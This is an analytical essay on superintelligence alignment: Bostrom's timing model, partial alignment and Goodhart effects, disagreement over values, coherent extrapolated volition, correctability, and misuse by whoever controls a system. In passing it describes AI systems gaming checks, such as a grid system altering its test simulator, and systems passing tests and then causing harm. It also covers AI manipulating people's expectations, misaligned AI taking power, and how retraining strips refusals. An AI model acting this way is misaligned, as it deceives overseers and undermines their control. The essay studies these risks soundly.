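The best-developed case for accepting the danger of building superintelligence now is that it could prevent many deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is dangerous too. He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

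In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching a superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the superintelligence could raise the average to only 60 remaining years, the limit would fall to 33%.

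Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people now alive, and he wrote in the paper's LessWrong discussion that he would not necessarily endorse that standpoint once everything was considered. In his richer models, which allow for safety research, the best course is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study it directly. He also explains how a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into military projects or leaving behind a harsh system of enforcement.

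One critic in the same discussion called the central choice "a terribly false dichotomy", reading the paper as offering either a superintelligence that can solve nearly anything or a world with no hope of becoming wiser or better coordinated. The critic argued that weaker and more specialised technology could also bring large benefits, and that each gain in wisdom would make later gambles a little safer. The critic did worry, however, that perhaps only a singleton could stop destructive technology from spreading. *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists*, a February 2026 post by Oliver Sourbut, similarly recommends using existing tools to fix weaknesses in how people think and decide, without waiting for radical changes to human biology.

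Bostrom's own formula shows how much this matters. If launching today carries a risk *p*, safety research reduces that risk at a rate *r*, and people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, then the wait that maximises life expectancy is

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the risk is 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, and people have 40 years left to live on average, the best wait is about eight months. If ordinary medicine raised the 40 years to 80, the best wait would be about six and a half years.

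Bostrom agreed, in a reply to another commenter, that progress in longevity medicine, perhaps sped up by AI short of superintelligence, would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait. He doubts that it will come soon, because trials and delivery take years, whereas near-superintelligent AI could quickly make the world more dangerous. In his more detailed model, a collapse in death rates just as the system becomes available lengthens the optimal pause, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains come early and distant years count for less. So the critic is right that a middle path exists and changes the answer, but how much depends mainly on how fast medicine can improve without superintelligence, which neither of them can know.

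The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life, as another commenter noted. If only 1% of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 53.6 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk below about 25%. But any risk would shorten the life expectancy of the other 99%. Bostrom leaves the question of who benefits outside the paper's scope, which is a fair way to keep a model simple, but it means that the 97% figure cannot support the claim that superintelligence would settle that question.

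Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build a superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. When a commenter on LessWrong raised a related complaint, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who ought to make it. He added that the processes that decide the outcome will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". Making them more legitimate is a problem of government that a superintelligence cannot solve, because the decision comes before the launch.

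## If alignment is only partial

In Bostrom's model, a launch either kills everyone or succeeds, and the delegation argument also treats a superintelligence as either aligned or misaligned. Developers might instead build a partially aligned system, which pursues most of what matters to people but omits or distorts some of it. Two models suggest that a small omission can do a lot of damage. In one, the system uses up whatever its designers left out, and in the other, one serious flaw removes most of the value from an otherwise excellent future.

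### What happens to the things designers leave out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only by giving a goal to a robot. The person values several things and always wants more of each. All of them draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each has a lowest possible level. The person can't list everything they value, so the goal includes only some of it, and the robot pursues that goal step by step as far as the resources allow.

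If the robot settles on a final state, everything its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If one of those things were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

Take a town with ten units of land, two covered by homes and eight by parks. The residents value both, but the council tells a system only to provide as much housing as possible, and the system builds on all ten units. The harm depends on how the residents value the two goods:

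| Homes, parks | Every unit counts the same (homes + parks) | Each extra unit counts for less (√homes + √parks) | Each good is worthless without the other (homes × parks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 10 | 4.24 | 16 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 25 |
| 8, 2 | 10 | 4.24 | 16 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |

Residents who would swap any park for a home lose nothing. The others gain from the first three units of building, are back where they started after six, and end up worse off as building continues. A council that judged the system by its early results would think it was working perfectly.

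Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, in which the harm has no limit. It requires that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The first column of the table doesn't meet this condition, because swapping parks for homes never becomes a bad trade there. At least one thing omitted from the system's objective must also be able to fall very far. If the law reserves four units for parks and the system cannot change the law, building stops at six homes and four parks. In the last column that is worth 24, up from the original 16. The model also applies only to things that compete for resources. A mathematical proof takes up no land, so the system has no reason to get rid of it.

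Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the goal because the others are harder to measure. The site's value is the sum of the four, whose squares can add up to no more than 100. If the two measured quantities start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, the site's value is 18.8. It rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 as the omitted two drop to zero. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarises experiments on language models in which Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall. Optimising the models harder for an imperfect score at first improved them by a better standard, then made them worse.

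### Small errors everywhere or a large error somewhere

This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Later work has shown that the law has exceptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is extremely large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, raising the measure keeps improving the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an unrelated gap has a variance of 1, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. In the paper's other case, the gap is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest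 where the goal is lowest, so selecting for high scores drives the goal towards zero.

Partial alignment is tolerable if the system is only slightly wrong about every outcome. Suppose people score every possible outcome from 0 to 1, and the system's scores are always within 0.05 of theirs. At worst, the system overrates the outcome it chooses by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05, so people lose at most 0.10. The danger comes from a system that is right about nearly everything but badly wrong about something.

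Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how easily a partly aligned AI could pass a test. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. It agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, a crash. The AI would pass any test that tolerates disagreement about a quarter of the outcomes, and would then cause the crash.

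Cross and colleagues also consider a system that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. This answers a criticism by the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only goals that leave something out. Suppose the town's system values parks, but counts each home as worth two parks and adds up the total. It will still build on all ten units. Including everything in the goal guarantees only that the system wastes nothing. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful goals of this kind exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one. They expect that the most natural results of strict training would be well aligned.

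Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to give a very capable system to make its goal safe. They consider goals that people fix in advance and that score only outcomes. A system that runs a power grid might reduce outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. Designers can correct any one such fault but cannot foresee them all. To make the goal safe, they would have to list many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable. The information needed is roughly the number of bits that specifies one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of outcomes on the list. Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

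The conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. If a system with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, 0.5 counts as safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, their formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The basic theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike similar ones. An extension lets the system generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but they still expect the total to be enormous.

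Designers may also build in an error without noticing. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system learns from people's choices and slightly confuses their goals with the means of reaching them, which is enough to cause severe misalignment. For example, someone who always rewards a system for saving money could teach it to hoard. Errors that differ between systems might cancel out across a large group, as *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) suggests, but an error that every system shares would not.

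### One bad factor

The product model concerns the value of a whole future. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (an August 2025 essay), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how likely a surviving society is to achieve most of the value it could have had. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best one people could realistically achieve. By their measure, a future is worth half as much as the best if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction.

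They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several largely independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. This treats flaws very differently from an average:

| Ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

A society that scored 0.9 on each of ten factors would look extremely successful, but it would miss the halfway mark, which requires about 0.93 on each. In the last row, raising the bad factor from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the future ten times better. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with one bad factor to a person who has good health, friends and money but suffers from severe depression, and whose life may go no better than most. If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is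 only about 0.03.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that society could ruin the future by getting the treatment of digital minds wrong. These minds may eventually far outnumber people. If owners can treat them like any other software, most of the beings in that future may live much worse lives than they could have had. If the minds instead get full voting rights, they may soon control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. A mistaken idea of well-being could also ruin the future. A world full of blissful machines with no friendships or achievements would be nearly ideal on one theory and nearly worthless on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many of these questions have no safe answer that every reasonable moral view would accept.

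Such a flaw might come from people's own values. Many societies that practised slavery considered it normal, and today people keep tens of billions of farmed animals in misery each year. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) warns that aligning AI with current values could make such blind spots permanent. A system could therefore match what people want now and still be only partially aligned with what they would want on reflection.

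### Views that are hard to satisfy

Whether a good but imperfect future counts as a failure depends on one's moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if, by its standards, many likely futures are close to the best possible, and "fussy" if very few are. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" that would delight many people, in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like, without war or environmental destruction.

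Most of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill examine are fussy, meaning that they make a mostly great future hard to reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because people could reach about 20 billion galaxies. A view might instead limit how much good humanity can add, so that one common-sense utopia provides at least half of that amount. But if it counts good and bad things separately and on the same scale, one star system of misery removes as much value as one star system of utopia adds. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fall short of "mostly great" because of a single miserable star system. The view becomes easygoing only if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible,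 partly because a tiny change in the balance could move an enormous civilisation from no better than extinction to nearly perfect.

In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which people avoid catastrophe could add far more value than removing the risk of catastrophe. If people have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the future that follows is worth 10% of the best, removing the risk adds 2 percentage points of value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the surviving futures perfect adds 72 (0.8 × 0.9). This challenges the delegation argument, in which nearly all the value comes from avoiding catastrophe. MacAskill still rates the two kinds of work as roughly equal in priority, because it is much less clear how anyone could improve the distant future.

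### How much the product proves

Multiplying the factors is an assumption, and it may make the result look better or worse than it should. A product of factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering across many planets. Allowing negative factors does not solve this, because two of them would multiply to a positive number. The factors may also rise and fall together, since a society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds. If the five random factors always had the same value, the expected product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03.

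The scores also depend on attitudes to risk. Taking the tenth root of every product leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, but raises the score of the future with one ruinous flaw from 0.05 to 0.74. The change affects only how gambles are valued. With the original score, that future is as good as a 5% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. With the new score, it is as good as a 74% chance. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that a guaranteed common-sense utopia intuitively seems much better than a 10% chance of the best future. They think this intuition is mistaken, but someone who trusts it can reject the product's low scores.

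People who mostly want health, security and time with their families could be satisfied by a small part of what a superintelligence could produce. For them, losing 95% of the universe's possible value might make no noticeable difference. This is a good argument if the concern is whether people will live well, but it is weaker for digital minds and farmed animals, whose lives could be bad even if everyone else was satisfied.

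A commenter under the summary argued that the philosophical questions can wait. If developers solve alignment and the people who command the AI are basically well-intentioned, those people will take time to reflect and find the answers then. One of the authors replied that the questions matter now, though the work is still exploratory. The commenter's plan can work only if people can still change the system's goals after they have reflected.

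### Systems that people can correct

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for ways to make an incomplete goal safe. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything its goal omits. If the town had two units of homes, five of parks and three of empty land, the robot would build on the empty land and stop. But designers who can't list everything people value will also struggle to list everything the robot must leave alone.

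Another option is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals. In the worst case even this fails, because the robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before the first revision, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. People can keep improving things if the robot never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its goal. For example, if the council checks after every new unit of housing, it can stop the building at five homes and five parks. If the system builds eight units between checks, the council will find no parks left at its first inspection. A late correction may not help much, because felling a wood takes a week and regrowing it takes a century.

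Limiting the system's power can also help. Marklund and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, even a goal containing very little information can leave people better off than before if the system pursues it weakly enough. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top share of actions, such as the best 10%, instead of always taking the best one. Such a system would rarely choose an extreme plan that exploits an error in its goal, but it would also be less likely to find an extraordinary cure. Partial alignment is therefore easiest to tolerate in a system much less capable than the most hopeful scenarios expect.

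### Which of the four problems fail suddenly

Losses in *distribution* are usually gradual. In an economy that grows 200-fold, as in *AI 2040*, ordinary people could receive 1% of the output and still have twice what the whole world produced before. But a system that aims only at growth would treat their consumption as waste and push it to the legal minimum. Giving people a small weight in the goal may not be enough. A 1% weight gives them 1% of the output if the system values output on a logarithmic scale, with each extra unit worth less than the one before, but nothing if it values every unit the same. A guaranteed dividend that the system cannot repeal would matter more than a slightly better goal.

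*Relations between states* can worsen gradually through small treaty violations, but nuclear war happens all at once. One country's missile defences can weaken its rival's ability to retaliate, so a system that protects only its own country may make the rival less safe until it attacks while it still can. Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding war requires no special theory of value, because avoiding war over many years means avoiding it in every one of them. Even a small yearly risk adds up, like the small chance of an aggressor in Yudkowsky's argument for a Sysop.

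The same arithmetic applies to the worst kinds of misuse. Even if a system refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a lethal virus, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. With fraud, by contrast, stopping nine-tenths of it prevents roughly nine-tenths of the harm. Misuse can also follow from an incomplete goal. A system told only to speed up vaccine research will treat safety checks on its customers as a delay.

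Government can decline slowly and then fail suddenly. Appeals and public consultations take up officials' time, so an AI that aims at fast decisions will cut them back, and each cut may look like a reasonable way to save time. Citizens can reverse these changes as long as they can remove the people in charge. Once they lose that power, they can no longer correct the AI's goal, and problems they could have fixed, such as a shrinking dividend or a neglected treaty, may become permanent.

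## If people disagree about what the system should be aligned to

The residents of the imaginary town that lost its parks all wanted the same mixture of homes and green space, but the council failed to tell the system about all of it. If some residents had wanted more homes and others more parks, a complete list of their wishes would not have solved the problem. Alignment is contested when people disagree about what a system should pursue and no target is acceptable to all of them, so designers could not tell what to build even from a perfect description of everyone's wishes.

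### A majority that never settles

Suppose three equally large groups, A, B and C, have to divide 100 units of wealth, and a superintelligence will carry out whatever the majority prefers. Each group wants as much as possible for itself. Somebody proposes that A and B take 50 each and C gets nothing. C can break up this alliance by offering A 60 and keeping 40. B, which now has nothing, offers C 55 and keeps 45. A then offers B the original even split, which gives B 50 instead of 45.

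| Current division (A, B, C) | Division that beats it | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 60, 0, 40 | A and C |
| 60, 0, 40 | 0, 45, 55 | B and C |
| 0, 45, 55 | 50, 50, 0 | A and B |

No division can end this cycle of votes. In any division, at least one of the three groups has something, and the other two can vote to take it and share it between them. Even an equal split loses to a split of 50, 50 and 0. Economic growth does not help, because the same thing happens when there are 20,000 units to divide.

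"Do what the majority wants" therefore does not determine a division, and the result depends on who makes the proposals and when the voting stops. If A, B and C start with 50, 50 and 0 units, an organiser who favours C could get it 98 units through two honest majority votes, by proposing first 0, 99, 1, which B and C prefer, and then 1, 1, 98, which A and C prefer. B would reject the first proposal if it foresaw the second, but a superintelligence that chose the order of the votes would be much better than the voters at looking ahead.

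Some political scientists see an advantage in these cycles. A group that loses today can form a new alliance tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep voting rather than start fighting. This works only while people can reopen the question, which they could no longer do if a superintelligence permanently put one division into effect.

### Choosing the rule

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. Arrow set five conditions that sound hard to reject:

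- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's choice between X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails on consistency, as the three groups found.

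The rules Arrow considered use only rankings, so one way to avoid his result is to measure how much each option matters to each person, which a superintelligence might do very well. Suppose it finds that a group's well-being is the square root of the units it receives, except that the members of C are ill and get half as much well-being as the others from any given amount. A rule that maximizes total well-being gives A and B about 44 units each and C about 11, because C gets less well-being from the same amount. A rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible gives A and B about 17 each and C about 67. Both rules are consistent and rely on the same facts, so somebody still has to choose between them, and C gets about six times as much under the second rule as under the first.

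Developers already face a small version of this problem when they combine many people's judgements of a model's answers into one training signal. Gerrit Großmann collects several results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard ways of combining such judgements can break basic consistency conditions, and Baum and Slavkovik argued in 2025 that aggregation may only move the moral choice elsewhere. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written list of principles, and concluded that none of these gives an AI's answer to a morally controversial question enough justification or political legitimacy.

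### Acting on what people would want if they were wiser

Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligence's goal, coherent extrapolated volition, starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to get box B. The superintelligence would act on what everyone would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, as far as those wishes agree.

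The proposal expects much disagreement to disappear once mistakes about facts are corrected. Where disagreement remains, the system refrains from intervening. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of a system that stops a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips but leaves them to choose their own pizza toppings. The system also considers how strong and clear preferences are, so a mild and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

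Yudkowsky also wanted a goal that rivals would have no reason to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and fearing that they would make a terrible mistake. They would reject advice to follow American values, just as he would reject advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side might advise the other to work out what everyone would want on reflection, because each expects to be proved right.

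This approach is ingenious, but it helps least with distribution. Holding back on pizza toppings harms nobody, while holding back in a dispute over wealth leaves the wealth with whoever has it. If groups A and B have 50 units each when the system starts, group C has none, and the wiser versions of all three still want more for themselves, C gets nothing. C does better only if wiser people care more about fairness and roughly agree on what it is.

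In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that people would agree after more reflection. People who walk ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. Likewise, people may agree about morality now because they have reflected so little. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, there is no particular reason for their conclusions to converge. Two people who both came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. They might also reflect in different ways, with one trusting intuitions and the other preferring simple theories. If there are such facts, people's beliefs are more likely to converge, but the truth may be so strange that few would want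 to act on it.

It would also be hard to check the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by some of the best features of America in 2000, such as interracial marriage. He thought that any good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge who is horrified may be seeing either a disaster or moral progress.

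The programmers would have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. One method lets the different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen participant decides everything. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Without a deal, the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% every resource in return for a promise not to build the hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with this objection and accepted it as a sufficient reason to reject the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the proposal, which he does not recommend for anybody's first superintelligence.

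### Principles that come from a fair process

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects disagreement to last. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason, so building that theory into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who remained unconvinced. He asks instead how people who disagree could fairly choose principles for AI, and considers three sources of such principles.

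One is human rights, which people in many cultures accept for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support are mostly prohibitions, and a system cannot work out from a ban on violence how to divide 100 units. Rights to food, education and health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Codes of AI ethics have the same weakness. A 2019 review of 84 such documents found that they converged on principles such as justice and fairness but differed substantially in how they interpreted them. Fairness might require only that a system avoid bias, or it might also concern how wealth is distributed.

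Gabriel's second source is Rawls's veil of ignorance. He thinks people behind it might insist that AI do the most for the least well off, which in the earlier example gives C 67 units. The economist John Harsanyi used a very similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose the highest average well-being, which gives C 11. The answer depends on how much risk someone behind the veil would accept. If they have an equal chance of landing in each group, giving C 11 units offers an average well-being of 5, compared with about 4.1 for giving C 67, but it is much worse for anyone who turns out to be ill. Knowing everything about human psychology would not settle which attitude to risk is fair.

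Gabriel's remaining source of principles is voting, which has the advantage that people actually endorse the principles chosen. But they must first decide whether individuals or states vote, and by what method, and they cannot settle this by a vote without already having a method. Gabriel acknowledges this danger of regress and thinks people have to design the best imperfect system they can.

*A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, defines an aligned AI as one that follows principles produced by a fair process, because its conduct has to be justifiable to the people it affects. Großmann replies that this only replaces the question of which values are right with the question of which process is fair. That is true, but the replacement is often an improvement. People who disagree bitterly about taxes regularly accept the result of the same election, partly because there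 will be another one. If a machine that nobody could stop carried out the result of a vote on how to divide distant galaxies, people could not reverse it in a later vote.

Someone also has to apply the agreed principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that when people judge answers to train AI models, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of cases. If voters agreed that everyone should get a "fair share", the superintelligence would have to decide what that meant in millions of cases, much as judges interpret a constitution. Razeghi adds that many of these choices show up only in a system's behaviour once people are using it, so an audit based on other material can miss them.

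### Trade between people who still disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade than about agreement. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. One group might want an ordinary good human life in the Milky Way, while a smaller group might want to create as much happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, each gets nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cares about digital minds could also pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. Superintelligent advisers could find such bargains and draw up contracts that nobody can break.

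This possibility and related arguments led MacAskill to raise his forecast. He once put the expected value of the future, if people survive, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10%.

Gains from trade depend on people wanting different things. Two religions that each want every temple for their own god have little to offer each other, although either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. The three groups are in the same position as the two religions, because they all want the same units and value them for the same reason. People who value each extra galaxy as much as the last also have little to offer each other. Forethought's essay suggests that wealth could make this more common, since people who have everything they need may turn to wishes that no amount of resources can satisfy. A bargain might therefore be easier to reach before everyone becomes very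 rich.

People also need something to trade with, so trade can improve an initial division of resources but cannot create one. In the 50, 50, 0 division, C has nothing to offer. If only a few people hold power, many moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. Voters can also prevent a trade, for example by banning something that the majority mildly dislikes but a minority values more than anything else.

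Threats are the most serious danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Threats can do great damage even if they are rarely carried out. If people use 1% of all resources to carry them out, and each unit used this way is 50 times as bad as an ordinary unit is good, about half the value of the future is lost. Even if nobody carries out a threat, decent people may lose most of their wealth to extortion because they are unwilling to make threats themselves.

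The contracts that make trade safe could also make threats believable, since people could bind themselves to carry out a threat even if they would later have no reason to. A singleton could forbid threats, but it would have to define them. An employer might call a strike extortion, while the strikers see it as a refusal to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or accepted by everyone, though they say they have not looked deeply into the problem.

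### When the system changes its own target

All these proposals start from what people value now. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* first argues that these values keep changing. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a great deal in a few decades, and AI systems that talk to people every day will help change them further. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", meaning that a system influences the values by which people will later judge it.

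Suppose a system has to keep citizens satisfied with their share of the wealth. It could do this by raising their dividend or by using thousands of friendly conversations to lower their expectations. Even without manipulation, people who have had little all their lives often come to want little, as the economist Amartya Sen observed, so high satisfaction is poor evidence of a fair division.

Arbital notes that people might go wrong even without the system's influence, for instance by altering their own brains until they were blissfully happy with anything. Designers who wanted the system to act on what people would have thought if it had never influenced them would therefore still need to say which changes of mind count as learning and which as damage, and people disagree about that too.

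Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined. This seems too strong if the only problem is that values change, because legislatures follow changing opinion all the time. The argument is stronger against a system far more persuasive than anyone else, since voters could no longer tell whether it was following their opinions or changing them.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises another problem, that people may be unable to give a superintelligence sensible instructions at all. He imagines humans who faithfully serve ants. In one story they build bridges and spear anteaters but do nothing when a disease strikes, because ants have no idea of disease. In another they have more freedom and breed anteaters on huge farms for the satisfaction of killing them. If humans are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise,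 they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot make a fungicide.

In the last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides to send a few ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. This is very close to coherent extrapolated volition, with the Council in the machine's role. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would be a different creature. He suggests that people may have to solve most of philosophy before they can align a true superintelligence.

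Conitzer allows that future AI may not be so far beyond people, in which case they could still give useful input with enough help. Questions such as who gets what and who decides are also much easier to understand than the physics of space travel. But new technology can make even simple instructions unclear. "Give everyone an equal share" is clear today, but it would not be if people could copy themselves within seconds, as in the Sysop Scenario. The system would first need to decide whether each copy is a person, and it could not settle that by a vote without deciding whether the copies may vote.

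### Who would have to lose

People with very different beliefs want cures for cancer, clean water and enough to eat. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that such goods are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them is little evidence that people share the same ultimate goals. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they wish for will both pay for a hospital. Once nobody is ill, the first may want to turn people into minds in permanent bliss, and the second may regard that as a kind of death. A superintelligence could therefore do a great deal of good before it had to choose between such views. Anyone who refused a cure would not stop others from having it.

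Stopping misuse means overruling people such as someone who wants to release a virus, but every legal system already does this and hardly anyone objects. The dispute is about how closely to watch everyone else. Some people would accept a little more danger in return for privacy and others would not, so a system would overrule the first group if it searched every private laboratory and the second if it didn't.

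Some conflicts between states can be settled without either side losing. Two governments that both want to avoid war can gain from a treaty that a superintelligence drafts and checks. If two governments claim the same island, one may give up its claim in return for money or trade. But if both regard their claims as sacred, neither will accept payment, and any settlement will overrule at least one of them.

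A superintelligence could make everybody richer than they are today without taking anything from anyone. But any division of the new wealth would disappoint some people, because for any division there is another that most people would prefer. Abundance makes this easier to bear, since a group that is outvoted may still be comfortable. It helps less with things in fixed supply, such as political influence or land in the centre of Jerusalem.

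Government is the hardest case, because many people care about who decides as well as what is decided. Even if a superintelligence passed the laws that voters would have chosen after years of careful thought, people who believe they should govern themselves, mistakes included, would not have what they want. If it left the decisions to voters instead, it would overrule those who want a wiser ruler to prevent such mistakes.

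## If one company, government or person controls it

If developers achieve only intent alignment, the system will do what its holder wants, so nobody has to settle these disagreements before it starts work. The holder is whoever can give it orders that it will follow, such as a chief executive, a cabinet or a president.

Success at making AI follow instructions can make misuse and bad government more likely. Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and has an AI that follows instructions only some of the time. It might plan the arrests badly or warn a newspaper, so the president would be foolish to rely on it. The plan becomes less risky for the president as developers make the AI more reliable.

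### Alignment methods that also help misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this as a dilemma. A misaligned system that outthinks people at nearly everything may take power for itself, while an aligned one may give its holder more power than any existing technology could. They don't think alignment leads to misuse by definition. A system aligned to everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody outside the group for it to harm. Their case rests on the methods that researchers actually use:

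| Method | What researchers do | How it could help someone misuse the system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI compare answers, and training favours the better ones | The system becomes more useful to people with bad aims too, and further training can remove its refusals |
| Representation engineering | They alter a network's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest | The same technique can make it less honest |
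| Corrigibility | They design the system to accept correction | Whoever gains control can give it new goals |
| Robustness | They keep its behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | There is no obvious direct way, though bad goals would also be stable |

Learning from feedback also teaches systems to refuse dangerous requests, but a tiny amount of extra training can undo this. An ordinary customer usually cannot do that training or alter the network's internal activity. The company that built the system can do both, and so can a thief who steals its weights or a government that coerces its staff. Refusals therefore protect people from the company's customers much better than from the company.

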